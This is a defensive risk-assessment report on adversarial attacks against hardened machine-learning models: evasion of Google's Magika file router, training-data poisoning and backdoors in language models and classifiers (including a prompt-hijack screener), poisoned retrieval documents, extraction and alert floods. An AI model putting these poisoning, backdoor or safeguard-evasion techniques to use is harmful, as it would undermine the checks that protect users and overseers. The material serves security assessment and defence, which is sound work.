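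None of these benchmarks covers payment records, customs declarations or benefit claims. For those, somebody has to write the list of changes by hand, starting from what a customer can do. At the bank, that list would include splitting one payment into several, sending money through a recipient the customer already pays, and waiting a week. A model hardened against small shifts in each number may have no protection against these.

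### Attackers without the parameters

An attack built on a substitute model is called a transfer attack, and it usually does less damage than one built with the real model's parameters. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) measured this on a hardened classifier of handwritten digits with a clean accuracy of 99.53%:

| Where the attacker built the attack | Accuracy under attack |
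|---|---|
| On the real model | 94.94% |
| On a second hardened model | 97.28% |
| On an ordinary model | 98.47% |

Secrecy cut the errors added by the attack by about half when the attacker used a hardened substitute, and by more than three quarters with an ordinary one. This result comes from one model on digit recognition, which is an easy task. But *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports more generally that attacks built on hardened substitutes transfer better, including to other hardened models.

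Anyone, including an attacker, can download RobustBench's hardened models with one line of code. Many of the models are also closely related. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that three of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on the leaderboard in February 2025 started from the saved parameters of two others. An organisation that adapts a downloaded model to its own task saves a great deal of computing, but an attacker can download the same original model and practise attacks on it.

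Attackers can usually fool an unhardened model even without access to it. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that transfer attacks on medical-imaging models succeeded 75.5–79.0% of the time against convolutional networks and 91.4–92.8% of the time against transformers. These rates hardly changed as the attack budget rose from 2 steps to 32. Such high success at 2 steps suggests that the models had no protection, so a hospital could use these figures as a rough guide to its inherent risk.

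A query attack refines an input using the deployed model's responses. It is usually weaker than a white-box attack, which uses the model's parameters, but *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports two exceptions, both models trained against few-pixel changes. The white-box attack left 75–84% of their pictures correctly classified, while a query attack left only 35–61%. The white-box attack used the gradient to calculate which small change would hurt the model most, but the training had made the gradient misleading. The query attack didn't use the gradient and kept whichever changes worked. A developer who tested these models only with that white-box attack would have reported far too high a robust accuracy.

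The query attack could make up to 10,000 queries per picture and see the model's scores, which showed whether a change had helped even when the model's answer stayed the same. The bank can deny an attacker both advantages. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simplified calculation to illustrate how much the scores help. Suppose a picture has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which would help the attacker if changed, and he may change 20 pixels and needs at least 10 of the helpful ones. He needs about 300 tries if he keeps only the changes that improve his score, but if he changes pixels blindly, with no sign of partial progress, he can expect at best one success in about 70 million tries.

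Real models are less tidy, and attackers can also make some use of yes-or-no answers. A payment has perhaps a few dozen features instead of a thousand pixels, so the search is shorter. But because the thief gets only a few tries per account, he is still better off practising on a substitute model if he can get the data to build one.

### Printed attacks and ordinary errors

RAND's printed patterns stopped fooling the drone's models above roughly 100 feet. Paper in a scanner is a much easier target, because it lies flat, close to the sensor and under even light. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied attacks on classifiers that read the marks on ballots. It treated changes below 8 steps as unnoticeable on a screen, but set the limit at 16 steps for the physical ballot. A developer who chose the limit by looking at a monitor would test only half the change an attacker could get past an election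 official. The same could apply to scanned invoices, cheques and customs forms, wherever the attacker controls the printing.

In the ballot tests, one classifier got nothing right when the attack could change each pixel by up to 64 steps, yet got 45.3% right at 255 steps, the full range. The higher limit can't have made the model safer, because it allows every change that the lower one does. The attack failed to find changes at 255 that it had found at 64. Robust accuracy depends partly on how effective the tester's attack is, and a real attacker may have a better one.

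An attacker can exploit a hardened model's ordinary errors without altering any inputs, so defences against altered inputs won't stop him. If he comes across one of these errors, he can submit similar cases until somebody notices. The best hardened ImageNet classifier gets 40.32% of photographs wrong under attack and 21.38% wrong when nobody attacks it, so more than half of its failures under attack are ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10 the share is about a quarter. ImageNet probably exaggerates the problem, because some of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds that look much alike.

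Hardening usually makes a model commit more ordinary errors. Bunzel compared hardened models with unhardened models of the same design and found that the unhardened ones were more accurate by an average of 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 7.9 on CIFAR-10. Only one hardened ImageNet model beat its unhardened counterpart, by 0.39 points. A thief who reuses ordinary errors may therefore be better off after the bank hardens its model.

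### The router in front of Gmail's malware scanners

The fullest public account of hardening a working system is about Magika, a model Google uses to identify file types. Thorough malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every email attachment. Gmail first checks for signatures of known malware. Magika and some older tools then identify each attachment's file type and send it to a specialist scanner, such as one for PDFs. Magika doesn't classify files as malicious or safe, but if it labels a malicious PDF as another file type, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

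In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika and then hardened it. They worked at Google and Google DeepMind, and several had built Magika, so they had unusually good access but were also evaluating their own work. Magika's creators had never claimed that it could resist deliberate attack. Gmail adopted it because it was more accurate than the older tools on many file types.

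Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail was running the same version, so anyone with an internet connection could mount a white-box attack. When the file didn't have to keep working, Nasr and colleagues could fool Magika 90% of the time by changing only 5 bytes. An attacker needs malware to still run, so the researchers repeated the test on seven common formats, changing only bytes that each format leaves free. They then needed 13 bytes to reach 90%, and with more bytes they succeeded every time. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end, so 13 bytes is a larger share of its input than of most files.

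#### Four defences that attackers could outspend

The first step was to give Gmail a private model. Nasr and colleagues tested each private version against adaptive transfer attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. The attacker had the public model, the training code, similar data and full knowledge of the defence except its secrets.

They began by retraining Magika from a different random starting point. An attacker with one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, down from about 90% with the real parameters. But an attacker can train several substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them. One extra substitute helped noticeably, and with enough of them the attack worked almost as well as one using the real parameters.

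Changing the private model's architecture lowered the attack's success rate further. The attacker raised it by training substitutes with a variety of architectures, but this did not guarantee success against a defender who also had plenty of computing power.

Hiding the preprocessing worked better at first. The private model read different stretches of each file, shifted by up to a few hundred bytes, and the attacker didn't know the shift. Attacks built on a single substitute model transferred poorly to the private model. When the attacker used up to 4,096 substitutes, each built on a different guess about the shift, the success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who first sent test files to the private model could narrow down the guesses and train fewer substitutes.

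In gradient unpairing, the defender releases a public model and deliberately makes its sensitivity to each byte different from the private model's. Changes that cause errors in one model should then have little effect on the other. This defense worked against an attacker who used only the public model, but it failed when the attacker used the same technique to build more substitute models.

None of the four noticeably reduced Magika's accuracy on ordinary files, and together they force an attacker who could once rely on a free download to run a sizeable computing project. That would deter many criminals, but not a group that sells malware for a living, which could spread the cost over every file it sends. Nasr and colleagues don't give the cost in money, so an assessor would have to work out what it costs to train several hundred or several thousand small models today, and expect that cost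 to fall.

#### Adversarial training

Nasr and colleagues trained three private models on attacked files, with budgets of 5, 10 and 15 changed bytes. Each model became more resistant to attacks within its budget, but once an attacker exceeded that budget, the attacks succeeded almost every time.

Adversarial training made Magika much less accurate on ordinary files. It identified 99% of them correctly before the training, 97% after training with the 10-byte budget, and less than 90% with the 15-byte budget. The drop to 97% triples the number of errors. The drop below 90% would make the model useless for Gmail, and an attacker could still defeat it by changing a few more bytes.

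In most common binary formats, the first 2,048 bytes can include more than 1,000 that an attacker could change without affecting what the file does. Nobody inspects those bytes by eye, so 100 changes look no more suspicious than 10. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their count of changed bytes doesn't fully capture an attacker's effort, and they use it mainly to compare defences.

The NIST taxonomy lists adversarial training among the few defences that have proven resilient. The two findings are compatible because the method protects against changes up to a certain size, which is valuable when something stops attackers from making larger ones, and nothing stops them in the case of malware. Nasr and colleagues also used a fairly weak version, generating the training attacks on the public model instead of on the model being trained, as is usual. The usual method might have protected better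 against changes up to that size, but it doesn't protect against larger ones either.

#### The keyed defence

The defence deployed in Gmail scrambles each file with a secret key before the private model processes it. It is based on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that mixes data in blocks of 16 bytes over several rounds. A single round leaves enough of the pattern for the model to work. More rounds reduce its accuracy too much, and full encryption would destroy every pattern it could learn from. The scrambling adds less than a millionth of a second per file.

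Without the key, an attacker can't reproduce the private model's inputs, so his substitutes resemble it less. Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitutes with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once. This well-resourced attacker succeeded 20% of the time by changing 50 bytes. Before hardening, an attacker with a laptop succeeded 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes.

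An assessor should still treat the 20% with some caution, because the people who designed the defence also chose the attacks used to test it. The figure also applies to a single attempt, but an attacker can open a free email account, send himself several files and see which arrive.

Nasr and colleagues name three remaining attack routes. An attacker who obtains the private model and its key has white-box access again. An attacker with a large enough budget for trial and error can search for working changes on the live model. An attacker who knows nothing about the model can still sometimes fool it by changing a large number of bytes at random. Nasr and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining successes with large changes are ordinary classification errors, which no secret key would prevent.

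The method may not suit other decision-support models. Nasr and colleagues think it works here because file types differ so much that the model can still tell them apart after some scrambling. They have not tested it on harder tasks. Fraudulent payments often look almost the same as legitimate ones, and scrambling the bank's records might remove the small differences that its model relies on.

#### What the demonstration had to get past

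Before they hardened the model, Nasr and colleagues got one malicious PDF through Gmail to an account of their own, with Google's permission. Besides fooling Magika, they picked a sample that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise, to avoid the signature check, and altered it to mislead the older file-type tools. They also removed the .pdf extension, because Gmail appears to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. Gmail also blocks .exe files before they reach Magika.

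The file opened normally without its extension in Ubuntu 22, a version of the Linux operating system. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension, which would make some people suspicious. One delivered file proves that the attack was possible, but it doesn't establish a success rate for the whole chain.

### The residual-risk statement

A residual-risk statement should give the attacker's access and effort next to every success rate, and should list the other controls that a successful attack must pass. For Gmail's hardened router, the evidence supports something like this:

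The defence's own designers estimate that an attacker can make the deployed model misidentify roughly one file in five by changing 50 bytes. This attacker has the public version of Magika and similar training data, and can train about 500 substitute models. Common file formats allow far more than 50 changes, and we have no reliable success rate for an attacker who uses them. An attacker who obtains the private model and its key can still defeat it, and we have no evidence that he would succeed less often than the 90% measured before hardening. Extended trial and error on the live service can also succeed, as can large random changes. The likelihood of these attacks depends on how well we protect the key, how many files one sender can test, and whether we notice the testing. To infect someone, a misidentified file must also avoid the signature check, mislead the older file-type tools, and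 arrive without an extension that Gmail blocks or sends directly to the right scanner. The recipient's computer must then open a file with no extension, or the recipient must agree to rename it. One file passed all of these controls before hardening, but nobody has measured how often others would, so the one-in-five figure describes the router's errors and can't be used as an infection rate.

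## Attacks that bypass the hardened model

Robust accuracy measures how often a model is still correct when an attacker alters its input. An attacker can instead target the model's training data, the documents it retrieves, the software that handles its inputs and outputs, or the people who act on those outputs. A model with excellent robust accuracy may have no protection against these attacks.

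### Poisoned training and feedback data

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer to a training record and to slightly altered copies of it, so if the record has a wrong label, the model learns the wrong answer for the copies too. The training may still weaken some poisoning by accident. Owners sometimes plant a harmless backdoor in their own model as a watermark, to prove later that a copy is theirs. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) reports from earlier experiments that adversarial training tends to suppress these watermarks, but that watermarks built with larger changes than the training budget can survive. A malicious backdoor would probably behave the same way, so an attacker could help it survive by choosing a trigger that exceeds the budget.

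The illustrative bank retrains its model on recent payments and labels a payment honest if nobody disputes it. A gang that moves money between its own accounts has no victim to complain, so its records enter the training data labelled honest without any tampering. The assessor needs to know how many such records it would take to change the model's decisions.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. Researchers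 used to express the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data, which made large datasets look safe because even 0.1% of one is an enormous number of records.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during the original training survives the safety training that normally follows.

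The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor depends on the behaviour and the set-up. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls (actions an AI agent takes in other software) in a 4-billion-parameter model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the training set. Backdoors commonly took hold from about 1,000 examples. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random starting point of the training, so one failed attempt in a test doesn't show that a given number of poisoned examples is safe.

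#### Do small numbers also work against classifiers?

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned a classifier that screens prompts for attempts to hijack a chatbot. He fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 546 clean examples plus malicious prompts that were labeled "benign" and contained a trigger, a citation of an internet standard.

| Poisoned examples | Malicious prompts that got through with the trigger | Accuracy on ordinary prompts |
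|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |

The figures for 15 and 20 examples are averages of three training runs, and the others come from single runs. Accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, was easier to poison, and five poisoned examples gave a 58% success rate. But Lelle's classifier is a language model, and he kept the amount of clean data fixed, so his results don't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters for other classifiers.

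Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, approach that question with mathematics. They calculate how strong a trigger must be, where strength $\alpha$ means how far the trigger moves a record away from its normal values, when the attacker poisons a share $\pi$ of one class:

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{(fixed features)} \qquad\qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{(learned features)}$$

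A linear model works with fixed features, while a neural network learns its own. If the attacker poisons one hundredth as many records, he needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model but only about three times as strong against the network. In experiments with small pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects, learned features also let the attacker use a weaker trigger, whatever share of the records was poisoned.

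This result is weaker than showing that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough. The formula depends only on the poisoned share of the data, so if the bank's dataset grew a hundredfold and the attacker added nothing, he would need a trigger about three times as strong. A large dataset therefore gives a classifier some protection, though less than a calculation based on linear models suggests. A stronger trigger is easier to see in a photograph, but in payment data it could go unnoticed because nobody looks at payments with low scores.

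Experiments on images give mixed results. In *CIS-BA* (2025), attacks on an object detector reached full strength once more than 0.9% of the training data was poisoned. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three attacks on a model that answers questions about pictures failed completely when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) includes two clean-label attacks, in which the attacker can't choose the labels. With a tenth of the target class poisoned, one succeeded 48% of the time and the other 2%.

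The clean-label results are the closest to the gang's situation, because the bank assigns the labels. The gang would probably need far more records than the 25 or 250 in the language-model experiments, where the attacker wrote both the examples and the labels. Those numbers are a better guide to what could be done by a bribed analyst, who could wrongly release 250 payments in a few weeks. The bank's model may not be a neural network, since many fraud models are collections of decision trees. The bank should therefore plant a harmless trigger in a copy of its training data and find out how many poisoned records it takes for the trigger to work.

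The main controls are to limit how much any account, supplier or analyst can contribute to the training data, and to delay adding new records so that disputes have time to arrive. The bank can also score the same set of past payments with each retrained model and investigate any pattern whose scores have dropped, though this check will miss a trigger that doesn't occur in that set.

Automatic filters help too. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reduced attack success to nearly zero in most tests. *RPP* (2026) guarantees that its filter will detect a poisoned record, but only under stated conditions and for triggers above a certain size. Attacks with smaller triggers usually had low success rates. The guarantee measures trigger size as a mathematical distance, which is as hard to interpret for payments as it is in certified robustness.

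### Backdoors in pretrained models

An organisation that buys or downloads a model also takes on any backdoor the supplier planted in it. A test of robust accuracy searches for harmful changes close to ordinary inputs, so it is not designed to find a backdoor trigger that lies further away. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls it intractable to test for every possible trigger.

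A malicious supplier can also poison more of the data than someone who slips records into another company's dataset. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers usually test defences with 5% of the data poisoned or less, while a supplier can poison any share of it. A defence that passes those tests may therefore fail when a supplier poisons 50% of the data.

Buyers can scan a model for backdoors before they use it. Lelle added phrases to prompts and looked for any that changed the classifier's answers unusually often. The scan separated clean from poisoned models perfectly when some phrases shared words with the trigger. When none did, it caught 83–87% of the poisoned models without flagging a clean one. The poisoned classifier reacted to almost any citation of an internet standard from the same series as the trigger, but much less to citations of other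 kinds of standard, so a buyer who tried the wrong kind could easily miss the backdoor. Lelle also examined the parameters directly, which worked perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but was only a little better than guessing on the 7-billion-parameter one.

A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Retraining on the buyer's own data may not remove a backdoor. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that planted behaviour could survive standard safety training.

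The buyer can ask for records of how the supplier trained the model, and can have a second model from an unrelated supplier check the largest payments. The National Academies also recommend monitoring the model's performance in use and testing the monitor by setting off a simulated backdoor. The monitor needs to measure accuracy within narrow groups of cases, because a thief who uses a trigger ten times a month will barely change the model's overall accuracy.

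### Poisoned documents that a model retrieves

Some decision-support models search a collection of documents before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). Suppose the bank gives its analysts an assistant that summarises what is known about a payment's recipient, using company registers, news pages and notes on earlier cases. A thief could publish a page describing his shell company as an established supplier. The assistant would find the page and repeat the false claim. Resistance to altered inputs doesn't help, because the assistant has read the page correctly.

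An attacker needs few documents. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, describe an earlier attack that changed the answer to a chosen question more than 90% of the time with five documents, and another that did so on several datasets with one. They built a three-layer defence that screens documents on arrival, ranks the retrieved ones by estimated trustworthiness, and seeks agreement on an answer among three language models from different companies.

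The tests used 100 questions and a collection of 2.68 million passages. The five-document attack succeeded 79% of the time with no defence and 1% with all three layers. A second version of the attack changed the formatting of the poisoned documents but kept their false claims. The screening layer let through all 500 test documents. Reformatting raised the attack's success rate against the full defence from 1% to 62%, though it lowered the rate against an undefended system from 79% to 56%.

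The remaining layers failed together because all three models read the same retrieved passages and repeated the poisoned text in them. Agreement between the models reached 96% in tests where the attack almost always succeeded. An analyst who treated that agreement as independent confirmation would have been most confident in the wrong answers.

Mohanty and colleagues prefer a different design, RobustRAG, in which a model answers from each passage separately and the system then combines the answers. One bad passage can then corrupt only one of those answers. The bank can also restrict who may add to the sources, show the analyst where each claim came from and when it appeared, and refuse to release a large payment based only on a single new page.

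### Tampered data and compromised components

A model can work correctly and still make a wrong decision because its input data is false. If a dishonest employee changes an account's recorded age from two days to nine years, the payment model will judge its payments as if the account were nine years old. Adversarial training might help against a small change to one value, but somebody with write access to the database can change every value by any amount.

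Attackers can also bypass the model through the software around it. Suppose the bank buys a service that reports whether a customer's device is familiar, and the bank's system fills in "familiar" when the service doesn't respond. An attacker who knocks the service offline lowers many scores at once without touching the model. Errors in Gmail's file router, another upstream component, can also keep a later component from working properly. Downstream, someone could raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.98 or add a recipient to a list of exemptions, which would let payments through even though their scores were correct.

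The National Academies consider ordinary break-ins the most likely route to an attack on an AI system, and say that familiar threats such as insiders, software flaws and compromised suppliers often outweigh newer ones. This is a 2023 expert committee's judgement, and the committee gave no incident counts. The RAND researchers and Raff and colleagues also thought that someone inside the network would have easier options than fooling a classifier. An assessor with limited time should probably check who can edit the model's inputs and thresholds before commissioning more evasion tests.

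Most of the controls are standard security measures. The bank should log each input as the model received it and compare a sample with the original records, which would expose the altered account age. It should hold payments when a component fails, and require two people to approve any change to a threshold or exemption list. If the share of payments scoring above 0.8 stays the same but fewer reach the analysts, something after the model has changed. These signs can also have innocent causes; the National Academies note that an update to a sensor's software can shift the data a model receives.

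### Extraction as preparation for evasion

Hardening doesn't stop an attacker from building a private copy of the model to practise on, because the attacker trains the copy on the model's correct answers to ordinary payments. Hardening might even help the attacker, since attacks built on hardened substitutes tend to transfer better to other models.

The copying of the Proofpoint spam filter shows that the method can work against a commercial product. The number of answers needed varies widely, and an attacker who starts from a pretrained model may not need many. Lelle's clean classifier reached about 96% accuracy after training on 546 examples. The thief would get 60 answers from his 60 tries, and a gang with ten times as many accounts would get 600. Payment records probably benefit less from pretraining than text does, so the comparison with Lelle's classifier exaggerates the danger.

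*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect other risks, lists watermarks and fingerprints as the defences against stolen models. A fingerprint identifies a model by features it already has, such as its answers to certain unusual inputs. Both help an owner prove that a rival is selling a copy, but they don't help against a fraudster who practises on a copy in private, because he never shows it to anyone. The bank has to withhold scores from him, limit tries across groups of linked accounts, and control who holds copies of the model. It can also watch for accounts that send widely varying kinds of payments with no apparent commercial purpose.

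### Floods of false alarms

An attacker can also overload the analysts who review the model's alerts by submitting large numbers of payments that look fraudulent. The model correctly flags these payments, and a more robust model would too, so hardening does not prevent the attack. Hardening can even add to the overload, because a model that loses accuracy on ordinary payments may send more legitimate ones to the analysts.

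Suppose the bank's model holds 2,000 payments a day and its analysts can review 2,400 (illustrative figures). An attacker adds 2,000 small payments that score above 0.8, so the analysts leave 1,600 of the 4,000 held payments unreviewed that day. If they choose cases at random and the bank releases unreviewed payments after 24 hours, each real fraud that the model caught has a 40% chance of going through.

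The bank's reaction to a flood of alerts can increase the damage. Managers who raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 to shorten the queue let through every fraud that scores between the two. If they switch the model off because customers are complaining about delays, they lose the screening. Tired analysts may also release payments after a glance, and the bank then trains its next model on those decisions, so a flood can also poison the feedback data.

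Neither the 2008 spam experiment nor the poisoning of VirusTotal provides a figure for how well a team of human reviewers copes with false alarms, so the bank would have to run a drill to measure this.

Account limits make a flood harder to carry out. If the bank freezes each account after three held payments, the attacker in the example needs 667 accounts a day. The bank can also group similar alarms so that one decision covers many, and review the payments with the most money at risk first. It should decide in advance what happens to payments that nobody has reviewed, since managers under pressure are likely to choose whatever clears the backlog fastest.

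### How defences interfere with one another

The bank will want to use several of these controls together with hardening. But a defence against one attack can make another easier, and two defences that work alone can weaken each other when combined.

Adversarial training makes a model harder to evade but more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Duddu and colleagues, who give this example in *SoK*, argue that this happens because defences change how closely a model fits its training data and how much it memorises about individual records, which are properties that other attacks exploit. They used this idea to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and experiments confirmed both, which is encouraging but limited evidence. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such effects, adds that adversarial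 training can also make a model less fair, and says that a comprehensive evaluation is still missing.

#### Predicting conflicts

Duddu and colleagues' Def\Con is a short flowchart for checking whether two defences conflict. It replaces a common rule of thumb that defences are compatible if engineers apply them at different stages (before, during or after training). Two defences at the same stage conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset, because it overwrites the earlier one's work. Two defences at different stages conflict when the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes. The standard example is backdoor watermarking followed by adversarial training.

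The researchers compared both methods with experimental results. They used balanced accuracy, which weights conflicting and compatible combinations equally, so guessing scores about 50%.

| Combinations | Def\Con | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| 8 from earlier papers | 90% | 40% |
| 30 new ones | 86% | 36% |

The 30 new combinations are the fairer test, because the researchers had refined the flowchart using earlier papers. *Unintended Interactions in Protecting ML Models*, a poster by Duddu, Szyller and colleagues, reports that Def\Con was right for 27 of them and the rule of thumb for 18. The experiments used small pictures of clothing and faces. The flowchart also ignores accuracy on ordinary inputs, so two "compatible" defences could still leave a model too inaccurate to use.

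#### Testing combinations

Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, tested combinations of defences instead of predicting how they would interact. They collected 35 published defences but could reproduce the results of only 14, partly because 11 had no public code and others no longer ran. They tested 11 of the 14 in more than 700 combinations, all on one small CIFAR-10 image classifier. Of 15 pairs of defences that earlier researchers had also examined, eight conflicted.

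Adversarial training conflicted with removing backdoors after training, although Def\Con had predicted that the two would be compatible. But combining adversarial training with the removal of suspicious records before training improved both protections. An organisation worried about both evasion and poisoning can therefore try cleaning its data before training. The order of defences within a stage can also matter. When the model also received adversarial training, removing suspicious records worked better before adding a watermark than afterwards, presumably because the filter would otherwise remove some of the watermark.

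Some of the smaller effects may be noise. Sharma and colleagues count a change of more than 2% as interference, yet they accept differences of up to 3% as normal variation when they reproduce a published result. Three of their 15 pairs also contradicted earlier findings, possibly because the versions of the defences or the data differed. They left out defences for tabular data, the kind of defence a bank would use for payments.

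An attack success rate measured with one defence in place may not hold after engineers add another. If they add backdoor removal to an adversarially trained model, for example, they need to repeat the evasion tests on the finished system.

The entries below apply the seven scenarios to the illustrative bank.

| Scenario | Access the attacker needs | Control | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
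| Poisoned training or feedback data | Accounts whose payments enter the training data, or influence over labels | Limits on each contributor, a delay before training, comparison with the previous model | Scores for one narrow pattern fall after retraining |
| Backdoor in a pretrained model | A role in building or supplying the model | Supplier's training records, trigger scans, a second model for large payments | Missed frauds share a rare combination of values |
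| Poisoned documents | Ability to publish or edit something the assistant searches | Restricted sources, separate answers from each passage | A recommendation depends on one recent page |
| Data tampering | Write access to a database or data feed | Edit restrictions, comparison of logged inputs with original records | The two sets of records disagree |
| Compromised component | Control of software before or after the model, or the means to disable it | Holding payments when a component fails, two-person approval of changes | Default values surge, or fewer payments reach analysts while scores stay the same |
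| Extraction | Many answers from the model, or a leaked copy | No visible scores, limits across linked accounts, control of copies | Linked accounts send varied payments with no commercial purpose |
| Flood of false alarms | Many cheap accounts | Account freezes, grouped alarms, a fixed rule for unreviewed payments | Small, similar alarms surge and analysts release payments faster |

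## Measuring how often attacks still succeed

The success rates quoted so far come from other people's models and data. To find out how likely an attack is to work on its own system, an organisation has to attack that system and count the successes. The test has seven steps:

1. Fix the threat model and the operating point.
2. Run standard attacks.
3. Design adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the defence.
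4. Check whether the defence merely hides the gradient.
5. Attack through the live interface, with a realistic limit on queries.
6. Plot success against the attacker's budget.
7. Report the uncertainty.

Most mistakes in this work make a model look safer than it is, so a surprisingly good result needs the most checking.

### Defining a success

At the illustrative bank, an attack succeeds when a fraudulent payment that a customer could make scores below 0.8. Testing software usually has the looser goal of changing the model's answer to anything else. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes image classifiers that exploit this by adding harmless "dummy" classes to the real ones. A standard attack pushes the picture towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, which is a dummy by design, and records a success. This does the defender no harm, and the attack never searches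 for a change that would. Standard test suites therefore severely overestimate how robust these classifiers are.

The same thing could happen with a payment model that has three outputs: release, refer to an analyst, and block. A tool that counts any output other than "block" as a success may stop at "refer", which doesn't release the payment. The tester can catch this by running the altered payments through the bank's real rules. If the tool reports hundreds of successes but the rules would have released almost none of those payments, the tool is using the wrong definition of success.

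Testers also divide by different totals. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for a set of tools that test models under attack, uses "robust" performance for results on all test inputs and "adversarial" performance for results on only those the model got right before the attack. In the earlier example of 1,000 payments, accuracy under attack is 70% on the first measure and 74% on the second (700 out of 950). The thief's success rate is a third measure, the share of frauds that the bank would release. If the 1,000 payments include 40 frauds and 10 of them score below 0.8 under attack (illustrative figures), that rate is 25%.

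The threshold has to stay fixed during the test. If managers later raise it from 0.8 to 0.9, the tester has to count again.

### Standard attacks

Standard attacks take little compute and quickly expose a weak defence, but two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compare 102 attacks on nine image classifiers. They gave every attack the same number of passes through the model, then scored it by how close it came to the best result from any attack at each size of change to the image. The widely used attack APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts. One of the four attacks they rank highest is their own, but that doesn't affect the comparison between libraries.

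A tester with a weaker version of an attack tool would report a robust accuracy that is far too high. One way to check the tool is to run it on an unhardened model first. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get nothing right under AutoAttack, so a tool that leaves such a model with 20% accuracy isn't working properly.

Even a good standard attack is only a first test, because its designers wrote it before they saw the defence. Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, defeated the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested and the 13 defences that Tramèr's group studied. They also defeated seven of nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Anish Athalye and colleagues broke these seven, which relied on hiding the gradient.

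*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also got past twelve newer defences for language models. Attackers needed even less effort to beat the layered defence for retrieved documents, which failed against reformatted poison. Mohanty and colleagues note that beating the older image defences took custom attacks, whereas an attacker could beat this one just by reading its specification.

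### Adaptive attacks

A case from 2024 shows what the extra work involves. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a classifier that makes noisy copies of each picture at several resolutions. It takes predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with a voting rule called CrossMax. The classifier was accurate and cheap to run, and it did well against AutoAttack. The researchers then adapted their attack in stages:

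| Attack on the CIFAR-10 version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| An ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, built on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The researchers made each change to counter a feature of the design. The voting rule gave the attack a misleading gradient, so they removed the rule from their copy of the model and used the results on the real one. The noise made each gradient unreliable, so they averaged many. All of these techniques had been public for years, and the researchers think breaking a defence is now mostly a matter of applying known methods thoroughly.

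Attackers' programs have bugs too. An earlier version of this report exaggerated the damage because the program measured the allowed change at each stage of the attack from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error. In the corrected version, one program saves the altered pictures and a separate program tests them against the original defence. The bank needs a similar separate program to check that its payment systems would accept each altered payment and that the thief would still get the money.

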